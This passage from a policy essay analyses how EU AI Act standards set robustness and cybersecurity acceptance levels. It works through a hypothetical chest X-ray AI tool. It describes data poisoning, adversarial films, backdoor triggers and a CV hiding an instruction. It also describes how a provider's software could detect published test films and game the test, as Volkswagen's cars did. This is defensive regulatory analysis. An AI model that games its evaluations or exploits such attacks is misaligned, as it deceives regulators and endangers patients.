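ISO and IEC have a separate series on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029. Part 1, a technical report, is an overview of assessment methods (ISO/IEC, 2021). Part 2 covers how to apply formal methods, which can produce a mathematical proof, a counterexample or no conclusion (ISO/IEC, 2023). The draft of part 3 covers statistical methods (ISO/IEC, 2025). Voting on that draft has closed, according to the project page.

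None of the three parts sets a threshold. The draft of part 3 requires the organisation doing the assessment to set one before the test, based on the task, the use and good practice, and to justify it. An organisation without a threshold at the start may choose one during development, after measuring how its system normally performs. Whether a European standard may leave this choice to the provider is in dispute.

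The draft covers how to measure adversarial robustness in two sentences. It suggests counting how often the network misclassifies inputs when an attacker may change them by up to a fixed amount. One of the attacks it names, the fast gradient sign method, changes the image in a single step and is much weaker than the attacks specialists now use. The draft doesn't mention data poisoning. Someone writing a standard for chest X-rays could use its general procedure, but would have to supply the attacks and limits.

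The benchmarks that the Commission must encourage under Article 15(2) could supply some of these tests. But when Tamponi and colleagues wrote in late 2025, it was still unclear what would count as an appropriate benchmark and who would create and maintain it. Researchers had built several, including RobustBench for attacks and WILDS for differences between training data and real conditions. These rank models but don't set a minimum score for use in a clinic.

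### Planting harmless poison

A regulator could also fix a test for the controls against data poisoning. An assessor would add a known number of wrongly labelled films to the data on its way to the X-ray company and keep a sealed list of their digital fingerprints. After a set period, the assessor would count how many the company's controls had caught and use the list to remove the rest before training. The wrong labels must go only into the copy meant for the company, because they could harm patients if they entered the hospital's records, so the trial provides little evidence about the hospital's own controls.

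Airports use the same idea to test their security screeners. Software adds images of guns or explosives to X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screener reports them. Neither the FIDO Alliance's requirements nor the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 includes a trial with planted training data.

If the assessor plants 60 wrong labels and the company finds 57, its controls have caught 95% of them. The trial can also give a rough estimate of real tampering. If the same controls find 19 wrong labels that the assessor didn't plant, there were probably about 20 in all, and one is still in the data. This estimate is reliable only if real poison is as easy to find as planted poison. A careful attacker could use correctly labelled films with a small mark in one corner, which rechecking the labels would not expose. The assessor should therefore plant several kinds of poison and report the results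 for each separately, as testers do with fake fingerprints.

### Cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen showed how a company can pass a fixed test with a product that breaks the limit in use. Software in its diesel cars recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and switched on the full exhaust controls only then. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess in 2014 by driving cars fitted with portable measuring equipment on ordinary roads. The company admitted the deception in September 2015. The software was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

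An AI provider can get a misleading test result without fraud. If the standard lists six attack programs, engineers will train the model against those six until it passes, and a seventh may still cause errors. A dishonest provider could also program its software to detect the published test films and refuse to clear them.

Regulators can respond by publishing the method and the limit but keeping the particular films and attacks secret and replacing them regularly. The FIDO Alliance partly does this. Its laboratories must give manufacturers the recipes for the fakes well before the test, but must tailor four of the 14 types to the product. Authorities could also buy the finished product as ordinary customers and test it in normal use. After the Volkswagen scandal, the EU added emissions tests on public roads, where the route and traffic vary.

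When tests are hidden, a company can't check in advance whether it will pass, and two competitors may face tests of different difficulty. Assessors can reduce this unfairness by running each new set of attacks on the same reference model and adjusting the limit accordingly. Each test also reveals some of the hidden attacks to the company, so the authority has to keep paying for new ones.

Surprise tests reveal less about AI systems than about car exhaust. Exhaust testers measure the same gases on any route, so a surprise road test shows directly whether the car exceeds the limit. Even a surprise attack on the X-ray tool shows only how it handles the attacks that the tester thought of.

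### A test schedule for the X-ray tool

A standard for tools that screen chest films might include the following tests. The numbers are invented.

| Test | Attempts | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Submit a film that someone has altered since the scan, or resend an old film under a new name | 300 of each | The tool accepts none |
| Give the model altered tuberculous films directly, using several attack programs and a full copy of the model | 300 films per program | It still flags at least half under the most successful program |
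| Add visible marks, such as squares, letters or clips, to tuberculous films | 300 films per type of mark | No type of mark lowers the share flagged by more than two percentage points |
| Plant wrong labels in the training data | 60 | The company finds at least 57 |
| Submit unaltered films of healthy people | 1,000 | The tool flags no more than 100 |

The last test stops the company from passing the others with a tool that flags nearly everyone. The test with visible marks would catch a crude backdoor, but not one with a trigger the testers didn't think of. Checking for the healthy friend's film would still require an unannounced test at a clinic.

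The standard could also require different tests for different uses of the same tool. A tool used for visa medicals should undergo every test, but if a hospital uses it to screen only signed films, the regulator might drop the test that attacks the model directly.

Experiments can sometimes supply a pass mark. Suppose the company has found, as in the evidence file imagined earlier, that 40 wrong labels do no noticeable harm but 300 do. If its controls miss three of the 60 planted labels, the assessor can be 95% confident that they miss no more than about 12% of labels like these. If an attacker changed 300 labels, at most about 37 would then remain in the data, fewer than the 40 found harmless. If the controls missed four, the bound would rise to nearly 15% and about 44 could remain, so the company has to find at least 57 of the 60.

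No similar calculation supports the requirement that the model still flag half of the altered films. That limit depends on how much an attacker could gain, how well the signature check works and how many missed patients a health authority will tolerate.

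## Whether a standard may let the provider set the acceptance level

A health authority might tolerate fewer missed patients than a company that sells an X-ray tool, so it matters who sets the limit. European standards bodies are settling this for all high-risk systems in the draft standard prEN 18282. If the final standard contains limits, an assessor can compare test results with them. If each provider sets its own, a notified body will have to judge the limit as well as the result, and a company that assesses its own hiring software will only have to meet a limit it chose.

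### Inside prEN 18282

The draft covers the cybersecurity duty in Article 15(5). The free sample, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), includes the introduction, the scope, the contents list and many of the definitions. The detailed requirements are only in the full text, and the German edition, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), costs from €149.80.

According to the headings, a provider first describes the relevant circumstances, such as how people will use the system and what an attacker might want from it. It then identifies vulnerabilities and threats, decides which risks are relevant and chooses measures against them. The draft deals separately with five kinds of attack: data poisoning, model poisoning, manipulated inputs, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. It has headings under each for the Act's five verbs (prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control). CEN-CENELEC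 uses "control" to mean limiting the consequences of an attack over time.

For two of the attacks on the X-ray tool, the company might fill in the headings like this:

| | Relabelled films | Altered film |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Two people approve every change of label | The tool accepts only films that the scanner has signed |
| Detect | Radiologists re-read a random sample of the training films | A program looks for signs of tampering in each film |
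| Respond | The company stops the release and sets that hospital's films aside | The clinic holds the result and takes a new film |
| Resolve | The company corrects the labels and retrains the tool | The company closes the route by which the film got in |
| Control | Radiologists read a share of the films that the tool passes | Clinics don't rely on the tool alone for visa medicals |

The provider then tests the system under headings for poisoning, adversarial testing, confidentiality, exploitation of the model, and red-team tests that combine several attacks. Adversarial testing includes choosing relevant attacks and stating what the attacker is assumed to know. That assumption can decide the result, because a tester with a full copy of the X-ray model will fool it far more often than one who sees only its answers.

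Another heading covers events that trigger testing during the system's life. Retraining is an obvious candidate. If a newly published attack also counts, the standard would require more than the Act does.

The clause on acceptance criteria is very short. In the German edition, DIN lists it on the same page as five other headings, while the measures take up about eleven pages. A clause that short can't contain separate limits for X-ray readers, hiring tools and face recognition. It most likely lets the provider choose the figures, perhaps with conditions on how.

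The draft also covers accepting risks, under an earlier heading. A company could accept a test result in which its model flags only half of the altered films, because the signature check keeps such films out, and still find the overall risk too high for clinics with old scanners. CEN-CENELEC leaves the wider process of managing risk to other standards. Its companion draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to public enquiry in the same month.

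No acceptance level in prEN 18282 could by itself settle whether the X-ray tool is resilient enough, because the draft covers only AI-specific weaknesses. It defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation, so the healthy friend's film is not one. That trick would work just as well on a human expert reading the films, so it exploits a conventional weakness, which the draft does not cover. The tool could therefore pass every test in the standard and still be open to this attack, which is the easiest one.

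CEN-CENELEC sent the draft to its members for enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the planned date. The German comment period closed on 15 July. CEN-CENELEC does not appear to have published the outcome of the enquiry. Its catalogue listed a forecast publication date of 12 January 2027, but that forecast dates from before the enquiry closed.

### Objective criteria and justified alternatives

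According to its scope, prEN 18282 provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. A principle in the introduction seems at odds with this, because it lets the provider use alternative measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if the provider can justify them in the technical documentation.

The two statements are compatible if the goal is fixed. Suppose the standard suggested adversarial training against altered films, and the X-ray company found that this made its tool miss too many ordinary cases of tuberculosis. The company could check signatures instead. If the goal were that no altered film produces a clear result in 300 attempts, an assessor could test signature checking as objectively as adversarial training.

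If nobody has fixed the goal, a company that can choose its own protective measures can also choose how much protection to provide. It could replace adversarial training with a program that catches one altered film in five, and state in its documentation that nothing better was attainable. An assessor might find this unconvincing but would have no agreed level to compare the detection rate with.

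A provider that departs from the Commission's common specifications must use a solution at least equivalent to them. But CEN-CENELEC's principle does not mention equivalence, and adding that requirement would remove much of the conflict.

The principle's legal weight is also unclear. Under the drafting rules that CEN and CENELEC share with the international standards bodies, an introduction should not contain requirements. But CEN-CENELEC instructs readers to interpret and apply the whole document in accordance with its principles, so a provider would have good reason to rely on this one.

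### What the Commission asked for

The European Commission sent its first request for AI standards, M/593, to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, before the AI Act was final. For accuracy, it asked for metrics and, where justified, suitably defined levels for particular kinds of system. For cybersecurity, it asked for solutions appropriate to the circumstances and risks, including measures against data poisoning and adversarial examples, but did not mention levels. In 2025, the Commission replaced this request with one that covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43 of the final Act.

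In an October 2024 brief, the Commission's Joint Research Centre called for the standards to set clear, prescriptive requirements that deal with risks to people's health, safety and rights. A standard that only lists things to consider would not be enough.

In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission explained that it would assess each finished standard with a checklist agreed with CEN-CENELEC. Three of the criteria bear directly on provider-set limits:

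- The text should leave no room for arbitrary choices.
- Tests should be reproducible and should demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way.
- Requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company.

A standard would fail the first criterion if it let providers choose any limit they liked, but it might pass if it gave them a rule for deriving the limit, because a choice made by a stated rule isn't arbitrary.

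The second criterion is harder to meet for attack tests than for most product tests. Two laboratories that attack the same model with "relevant" attacks may get different results, as the re-tests of purification defences showed, whereas laboratories that crash a car into a barrier at the same speed will get similar readings. To make the test reproducible, the standard would have to specify the attack programs, the number of attempts and the attacker's knowledge, and those details would soon be out of date.

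The third criterion raises doubts about the phrase "not reasonably attainable". A defence may be unattainable because nobody knows how to build it for that kind of model, or because a small company can't afford it. In the second case, the patient still faces a risk that a manufacturer with more money could have reduced. The same criterion also makes it awkward for a standard to require skilled testers, although the result depends on them.

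The European Commission has already ruled one AI standard unsuitable for meeting the Act's rules on quality management. It examined ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and found "foundational differences" in the understanding of risk.

prEN 18282 still has a trace of the same problem. A note to its definition of cybersecurity risk, based on an older information security standard, refers to threats that "cause harm to an organization". The introduction does mention harm to safety, health and fundamental rights, so the note's wording may just be left over from the older standard. The wording would matter a great deal if providers set their own limits, because a company that considered only its own losses would weigh lost sales and lawsuits rather than untreated patients.

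The Commission also reviewed all the draft AI standards in February 2025 and found problems with the level of detail in their technical requirements. The review took place more than a year before prEN 18282 went to enquiry, so CEN-CENELEC may have dealt with those problems since.

### Why providers might be the right people to choose

A single limit for all high-risk systems would make little sense. If one altered CV in 20 fools a hiring tool, an employer may interview a few unsuitable people, but the same rate for altered faces at a border gate lets a criminal keep trying until one works. The right limit for a single product also depends on where it is used. For the X-ray tool, it differs between hospitals with signed films and those without them.

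The provider knows the system's surroundings better than a standards committee does. It can see which attacks its other protections stop and how much a stronger defence would reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. A committee that had to agree on acceptance levels for every use would probably take years, and might agree only on levels that every member's product could already meet.

The Act also supports letting providers set the level. Article 15(5) requires solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", and a fixed figure in a standard could be inappropriate for some of the systems it covered. Providers would still not have complete freedom, because Article 9(5) requires them to eliminate or reduce the risks they identify as far as technically feasible. A provider that knew how to stop an attack but set a lenient limit to avoid the work would break that rule.

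European medical device law has accepted a similar arrangement. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify acceptable levels. The Commission cited the European edition under the Medical Device Regulation in 2022. "Objective criteria" can therefore mean criteria that the manufacturer writes down in advance and anyone can check, even if another manufacturer would have written different ones.

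Annexes to the 2012 European edition of that standard listed seven points on which it differed from the device directives then in force, including the manufacturer's discretion over which risks were acceptable. The directives required manufacturers to reduce all risks as far as possible, so a company could not leave a small risk unreduced by declaring it negligible. The later edition kept the manufacturer's criteria, with a note that they must comply with the regulation.

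This is a good precedent for the X-ray tool, because a notified body reads the manufacturer's criteria and can object to them. It is a much weaker one for hiring tools, which no outsider has to assess before sale.

### Why providers might choose what they can pass

Suppose two companies make tools that screen chest films. The first requires its model to still flag 60% of altered films, measures 58% and fails. The second requires only 30%, measures 35% and passes. Only the worse tool reaches the market, and the first company now has a reason to set a lower limit next time.

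A company can also make sure it always passes by testing first and choosing the limit afterwards. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 would normally require a limit before the test, but a company can run private tests before the official one, and an outsider would struggle to prove that it had.

Presumption of conformity makes this more serious. If the Commission cites the standard and the second company meets every clause of it, a market surveillance authority that considered 35% far too low would have to show that the tool breaks the law. Without the presumption, the company would have to defend its 30%.

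Whoever chooses the attacks has almost as much influence as whoever sets the acceptance level. A standard could require every X-ray tool to flag 60% of altered films, but a company that tested with a weak attack would still pass. A standard may therefore do more good by specifying the attacker's knowledge and the minimum effort for each test than by specifying a percentage. These requirements are also easier to set for many different products at once.

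### Limits that follow from a rule

A standard could fix the rule for deriving a limit and let each provider calculate its own. For relabelled films, the rule might require the company's controls to keep the number of wrong labels in the training data below the number its experiments have shown to be harmless. The X-ray company might calculate a limit of 40 wrong labels, and another company with more films might calculate 90. An assessor could check both limits by repeating the experiments.

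The rule must also specify the attack that the controls have to withstand. Otherwise, the company could assume that nobody would change more than 50 labels. A cautious standard might require it to assume that an attacker controls all the data from its least secure hospital. The company would then have to know what each hospital supplied, which gives it another reason to keep good records.

This approach doesn't work for altered films, because no experiment can establish how many of them the model should flag, so somebody has to choose the number. A provider could propose a figure and give its reasons, but it is better for a health authority or a sector standard to set the final limit, because the provider gains from a lenient one and patients bear the consequences.

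Publishing the limits would help in either case. If the standard required providers to include the limit, the attack and the number of attempts in the instructions for use, a clinic could compare the two companies above and ask the second why it accepted 30%.

### Devices without passwords

The Commission has already had to decide how to treat a security standard that left some choices too open. That standard, EN 18031, covers radio equipment such as internet-connected cameras, smart toys and devices that handle payments. The manufacturer works through decision trees for each security function and justifies its answers. The result is pass, fail or not applicable, rather than a numerical score.

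In January 2025 the Commission cited the standard in its Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138, but with restrictions:

| Subject | What the standard allowed | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords | A user could choose not to set and use one | No presumption of conformity for equipment that permits this |
| Toys and childcare equipment | Forms of access control that might not give parents control | No presumption unless parents or guardians can control access |
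| Updates of equipment that handles money | Any one of several methods of protecting updates | No presumption for these methods, because none is sufficient on its own |
| Explanatory text | Sections headed "rationale" and "guidance" | These sections give no presumption |

The Commission identified particular choices that could leave a device too weak and withdrew the legal benefit from them, without calculating a minimum level of security. The rest of the standard kept its effect, so manufacturers of ordinary equipment with compulsory passwords could still use it.

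The European Commission could cite prEN 18282 but exclude the principle on alternative measures, much as it excluded the guidance in EN 18031. It might also withhold the presumption of conformity wherever a provider sets its own limit without following a stated rule. Providers could still choose their limits but would have to justify them.

Restrictions on a standard matter more for radio equipment than they would for many AI systems. A manufacturer whose camera works without a password can't rely on its own assessment and needs a notified body. A face-recognition provider that relied on a restricted part of an AI standard would also need one, but the provider of a hiring tool would assess its own system with or without the restriction.

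A restriction can also come later. Under the EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation, a member state or the European Parliament can object formally to a standard that doesn't fully satisfy the law. The Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. A national health authority that saw X-ray companies choosing very low limits could ask its government to use this procedure.

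### If the Commission writes the rules itself

The European Commission can't rewrite a standard that it finds too lenient. In its reply, it said that the standards organisations decide the technical content, and that it may not interfere as long as they follow the correct procedure and the result meets the law. Its officials attend JTC 21 as observers without a vote.

As a fallback, the Commission may adopt common specifications under Article 41 if the standards organisations refuse its request, or if their standards are late, fall short of the request or deal inadequately with fundamental rights. It must consult the Act's advisory forum, and must repeal the specifications once it cites a standard that covers the same requirements.

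Under common specifications, a public body, the Commission, would set the acceptance level, or at least the rule for deriving it. Member states would vote on the text in committee, and citizens could read it free of charge. But the Commission has no better measure of robustness than anyone else. If it tried to set a figure for every use, it would face the same difficulty as CEN-CENELEC and have fewer engineers to work on it. It could more easily write specifications for a few uses where the harm is severe and a good test exists, such as face recognition at borders.

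In February 2026 the European Commission was considering guidance to fill gaps left by the delay in the standards. It was not planning common specifications but said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Guidance gives no presumption of conformity, so a provider that followed it would still have to prove conformity.

There may be enough time for the ordinary route. CEN and CENELEC opened the enquiry on the quality management standard EN 18286 at the end of October 2025. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, the Commission announced its citation on 19 October 2026, making it the first harmonised standard under the Act. If prEN 18282 moved at the same speed, the Commission would cite it in about May 2027, roughly seven months before the duties begin for hiring tools. A dispute over acceptance criteria could easily use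 up those seven months.

### What the neighbouring standards add

EN 18286 covers the provider's quality management system, which Article 17 requires, including how the provider organises design, testing and documentation. The X-ray company could follow the standard and have excellent procedures for approving a limit, but this would not create a presumption that the limit satisfied Article 15.

Another CEN-CENELEC draft, prEN 18229-2, covers accuracy and robustness in the Act's sense, so the new X-ray machine belongs there and the visa applicant's altered film in prEN 18282. A tester may use similar methods for both, but an acceptable error rate under ordinary blur is weak evidence of how the system will perform against an attacker who looks for the worst possible change.

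ETSI, Europe's standards organisation for telecommunications, has already finished a standard on AI security, EN 304 223. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* describes it as a set of baseline requirements that address risks including data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. The catalogue entry for ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026) lists a version of only 16 pages. The Commission addressed its request for the Act's standards to CEN and CENELEC. A provider can use ETSI's text as a checklist, but following it gives no presumption of conformity under the Act.

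### Who is in the room

The experts who draft prEN 18282 may work for companies that will have to follow it. This is partly unavoidable, because those companies employ many of the people who understand attacks on AI. But it matters more when the experts are deciding whether companies may set their own limits.

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The group argued that large technology companies dominated the work on AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and open the minutes and working documents to the public.

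The European Commission replied that it had no official figures on whom the experts represent, but cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts in JTC 21. That is some evidence against the complaint, although an "independent" expert may be a consultant with industrial clients. The Commission also named consumer, trade union, children's rights and equality organisations that take part, but no patients' organisation.

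CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct forbids participants from revealing each other's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes. The online platform shows only which national body appointed an expert. No public record therefore shows whether the person who wrote the principle on alternative measures works for an AI provider.

The Commission argued against applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, because this would exclude AI providers and deprive the work of expertise. That is a fair objection to banning conflicts of interest, but it doesn't apply to a requirement to disclose them.

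The Commission also treats draft standards differently from cited ones. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public interest requires access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission argues that drafts fall outside the ruling because they have no legal effect, and that releasing working documents would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out in her letter *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the court had not decided whether the public interest might also extend to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

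Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. In the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission had taken steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged it to press those bodies for more openness and made several suggestions. Her office announced the suggestions two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

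Her suggestions do not bind CEN-CENELEC. Unless it changes its practice, the public will have to buy the draft to read the clause on acceptance criteria, and may get free access only after the Commission has cited the standard and the clause has legal effect.

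## Whether approval predicts resistance in use

A limit on successful attacks is useful only if systems that meet it are harder to attack in use. Authorities have long approved cars, medical devices and smart cards on the basis of audits, documents and tests, but researchers have rarely checked whether attackers succeed less often against the approved products. No such study appears to exist for AI systems, and none could yet have tested Article 15 of the EU AI Act, because its duties begin in December 2027.

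The most convincing evidence would come from an experiment that randomly assigned companies to go through approval or not, then counted the successful attacks on each group. Nobody seems to have run one for any of the five approaches, so the evidence comes from weaker comparisons, mostly in neighbouring fields.

### Fourteen states and 31,000 factories

The best study of process rules concerns pollution. In the 1990s, 14 American states began requiring factories to review how they used toxic chemicals and to plan how to reduce the risk, without requiring any particular reduction. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on just over 31,000 factories to compare those under such laws with those elsewhere:

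effect = change in releases under the law − change in releases without it

The subtraction removes anything that affected all factories equally, such as a recession. State legislatures decided which factories had to plan, so the result doesn't depend on careful companies volunteering.

Factories under the laws reduced their toxic releases more than other factories did and were more likely to cut pollution at its source. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020) reports Bennear's estimate of a 30% reduction, but also that the difference had disappeared once the laws had been in place for six years. Perhaps the first plans revealed cheap improvements that other factories later found for themselves, or planning became routine.

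The data came from the factories' own reports. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* warns that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them.

Other studies of management rules are less encouraging. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, describe a survey of 3,200 factories, some of which adopted management systems because customers insisted. Those factories reported more progress on energy use, recycling and spills, but not on other measures. In a voluntary programme for metal finishers, many of the improvements came before the programme started. Coglianese and Nash also leave open whether the gains come from management systems or from committed managers. If they come from the managers, forcing a reluctant X-ray company to adopt a good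 process will achieve little.

A factory that plans for only half its sources of pollution still releases less, but an attacker, unlike a chemical, can look for whichever route the X-ray company's plan missed.

### Careful companies and their certificates

Cyber Essentials, a British scheme launched in 2014, certifies that an organisation has five basic kinds of protection, including firewalls and prompt software updates. At the lower level the organisation assesses itself and submits its answers for review. The higher level adds independent testing. Certificates last a year.

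Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the UK government, cites data in which certified organisations made 80% fewer insurance claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. In the government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister put the difference at 92%. The NCSC, Britain's cyber security agency, attributes the 92% figure to the provider of the free insurance that comes with the certificate.

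Neither figure shows how many claims the certificate prevented. The Record reports that fewer than 1% of eligible organisations held one. Those that seek a certificate are probably more careful than most. Certified organisations told Pye Tait Consulting that they would very likely have adopted the protections anyway.

Imagine that the certificate has no effect, and that each year 1% of careful organisations and 8% of careless ones make a claim. If 95% of certified organisations are careful but only 20% of the others are, the claim rates are:

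certified: 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 8% = 1.35%

uncertified: 0.20 × 1% + 0.80 × 8% = 6.6%

Under these assumptions, certified organisations make about 80% fewer claims even though the certificate has prevented none. The assumptions are fairly extreme, and in a 2015 test cited by Pye Tait Consulting, the protections dealt with 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities covered. The scheme therefore probably prevents some attacks, but the insurance data can't show how many. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) found a clear case of the same problem in a voluntary pollution scheme, where emissions fell but participation was not associated with the fall.

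Pye Tait Consulting did not try to measure successful attacks, because they may be rare and organisations may not disclose them. It also chose a single survey over tracking organisations before and after certification, because the survey was quicker. Asked whether they had seen fewer incidents since using the scheme to manage their suppliers, 8% of users said yes, 35% said no and 57% couldn't tell. The minister nevertheless said organisations that require the certificate from suppliers have fewer such incidents.

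The bias can also run the other way, because companies often buy protection after an attack. Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, studied 993 Israeli firms that knew of a 2017 government directive on cybersecurity. Firms with more precautions were more likely to report a recent attack. To correct for this bias, the researchers used only the differences in precautions associated with having fully implemented the directive, which firms had probably done before the attacks. The result then reversed, and for the riskiest firms, six basic precautions lowered the estimated chance of an incident from 80% to 42%.

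That estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from a fall of 81 percentage points to a rise of 5. The method also assumes that firms that followed the directive were safer only because of their precautions, but they may have been more vigilant in other ways. And the survey counted every attack a firm had to handle, including failed attempts.

Evidence on ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, is even thinner. Gandal and colleagues cite a study of Norwegian grid operators that found mixed effects on technical security. Mirtsch et al. (2021) asked 125 organisations about their experience with the standard, and *The stock market impact of information security* (2019) measured share prices instead of attacks. Pandey compared certified and uncertified organisations in a student thesis on 40 major breaches, but a sample of breaches can't show how many certified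 organisations avoided one.

*Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) reports that incidents fell by an average of 35% across 15 organisations after they changed their security controls. There was no comparison group, so some of that fall may only reflect organisations seeking help after an unusually bad few months.

### Flaws in approved products

Common Criteria certification is a closer parallel to approving an AI system, because evaluators attack the product itself. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, wrote software that compared 5,356 certificates with a public vulnerability database and found vulnerabilities in 362 certified products. The true number is probably higher, because the software could match only 684 certificates to any product in the database. About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after certification.

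Products that evaluators had tested against stronger attackers had almost as many vulnerabilities as the rest (a correlation of −0.08, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship), but those vulnerabilities were less severe on average (−0.34). This is modest evidence that harder tests catch the worst mistakes. However, Janovsky and colleagues had no uncertified products for comparison, and the number of known vulnerabilities depends partly on how hard outsiders look for them.

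Some products that passed demanding evaluations had serious weaknesses. In 2017 researchers revealed that attackers could work out secret keys generated by certified chips, including the chips in Estonian identity cards. *SoK* (2026), a review of failures in Common Criteria evaluations, describes a certified PIN-entry device that someone defeated with a paperclip and a small hole in the case.

A product may keep its certificate while the weakness remains. In one case Janovsky and colleagues found, the vendor left a vulnerable feature in place and updated the manual so that users would keep it switched off. *Chain of trust* (2024) reports that some vendors responded to a vulnerability by narrowing what the certificate covered. A regulator that counted valid certificates would not detect either of these responses.

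No one seems to have compared successful attacks on cars or medical devices before and after the newer rules. In July 2025 the security firm PCA Cyber Security published four flaws in Bluetooth software used by Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and Skoda. It had reported them to the supplier in May 2024, before Regulation 155 covered all new cars, so the flaws are weak evidence about the regulation. In January 2025 American authorities warned that a patient monitor made by Contec could send patient data to an outside address, but that model predates the FDA's 2023 powers. Even a good count of flaws would be hard to interpret, because a rise might only mean that more people were looking for them.

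### Why approval goes out of date

Even if approval predicts resistance on the day a product goes on sale, later changes can invalidate the assessment. The X-ray company might retrain its model on data that includes poisoned films. Clinics might buy new scanners that cause a tamper-detection program to raise so many false alarms that staff ignore it. Attackers might publish better methods. If there is a 20% chance each year that one of these changes invalidates the assessment, the chance that it still holds after five years is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

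European law responds in four main ways:

| Rule | When it applies | What the company must do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring after sale (AI Act, Article 72) | Throughout the system's life | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs | Attacks that leave no trace in the data |
| Serious incidents (AI Act, Article 73) | The system has caused serious harm, or probably has | Report within 15 days, 10 for a death, or 2 for widespread breaches or disruption of critical infrastructure | Attacks without serious harm |
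| Substantial modification (AI Act) | An unplanned change affects compliance, or the intended purpose changes | Have the system reassessed | New attacks on an unchanged system |
| Vulnerability reports (Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14) | The manufacturer learns that an attacker is exploiting a vulnerability | Warn authorities within 24 hours, give details within 72, and report fully within 14 days of a fix | Vulnerabilities that nobody is known to have exploited |

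The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty, which began on 11 September 2026, is better suited than the AI Act's to learning about attacks because it doesn't depend on harm. If an applicant hid an instruction in a CV and got an interview, the provider of the hiring tool would probably not have to report a serious incident under the AI Act. But the same trick might count as an exploited vulnerability if the tool was a software product covered by the Cyber Resilience Act.

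The X-ray company has no such duty, because its tool is a medical device. Article 73 also requires the company to report only breaches of fundamental rights, and leaves other serious incidents to device law. If an altered film led to a missed case of tuberculosis, the company would have to report it under device law only if somebody connected the patient's illness with the tool.

Reporting duties may not reduce attacks by themselves. Between 2003 and 2018, every American state adopted a law requiring firms to tell people when a breach exposes their data. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, compared changes across states as these laws came in and found no systematic evidence that breaches decreased. However, such laws can also bring more breaches to light, which could hide a real improvement.

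### Ten attacks and two reports

Suppose attackers fool the X-ray tool ten times in a year, and clinics have a 20% chance of detecting each success. On average, the regulator hears of two, and it may hear of none. If it heard of none, it could say with 95% confidence only that at most 13 attacks had succeeded, and it would need to know the detection rate to say even that.

Reports can also make the safer tool look worse. An approved tool might suffer 10 successful attacks and detect five of them because the regulator insisted on good monitoring. An unapproved tool might suffer 20 and detect only two. The approved tool would then generate more reports despite suffering half as many successful attacks.

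Unannounced tests at clinics can provide an estimate of how often clinics notice attacks that get past the tool. If testers get 50 altered films past the tool and clinics notice ten, the rate is about 20%, and two reports of real attacks suggest about ten successful attacks in all. As with planted labels, this estimate of the total is too low if real attackers hide their work better than the testers do.

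### A trial with hidden attacks

Hidden tests could also show whether approval works. Before the duties begin, a public authority could invite makers of tools that read X-rays and similar images to volunteer for early assessment, then draw lots to decide which half to assess first. Since all the companies would be volunteers, both groups would probably include careful ones.

Attack teams would receive each tool with its login, signature checks and other protections, but with nothing to show whether it had been approved. They would have the same access to every tool and 20 working days for each. They would try to get altered films past each tool and to slip wrong labels into a copy of its training data. The authority would record which attacks worked, how many hours they took and whether the company noticed. It would repeat the attacks after one and two years, using the latest methods, while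 the companies updated their tools as usual. The second group would not be assessed until the end.

The number of tools needed depends on the size of the effect. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of unapproved and approved tools that the teams defeat. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly:

n = 7.84 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

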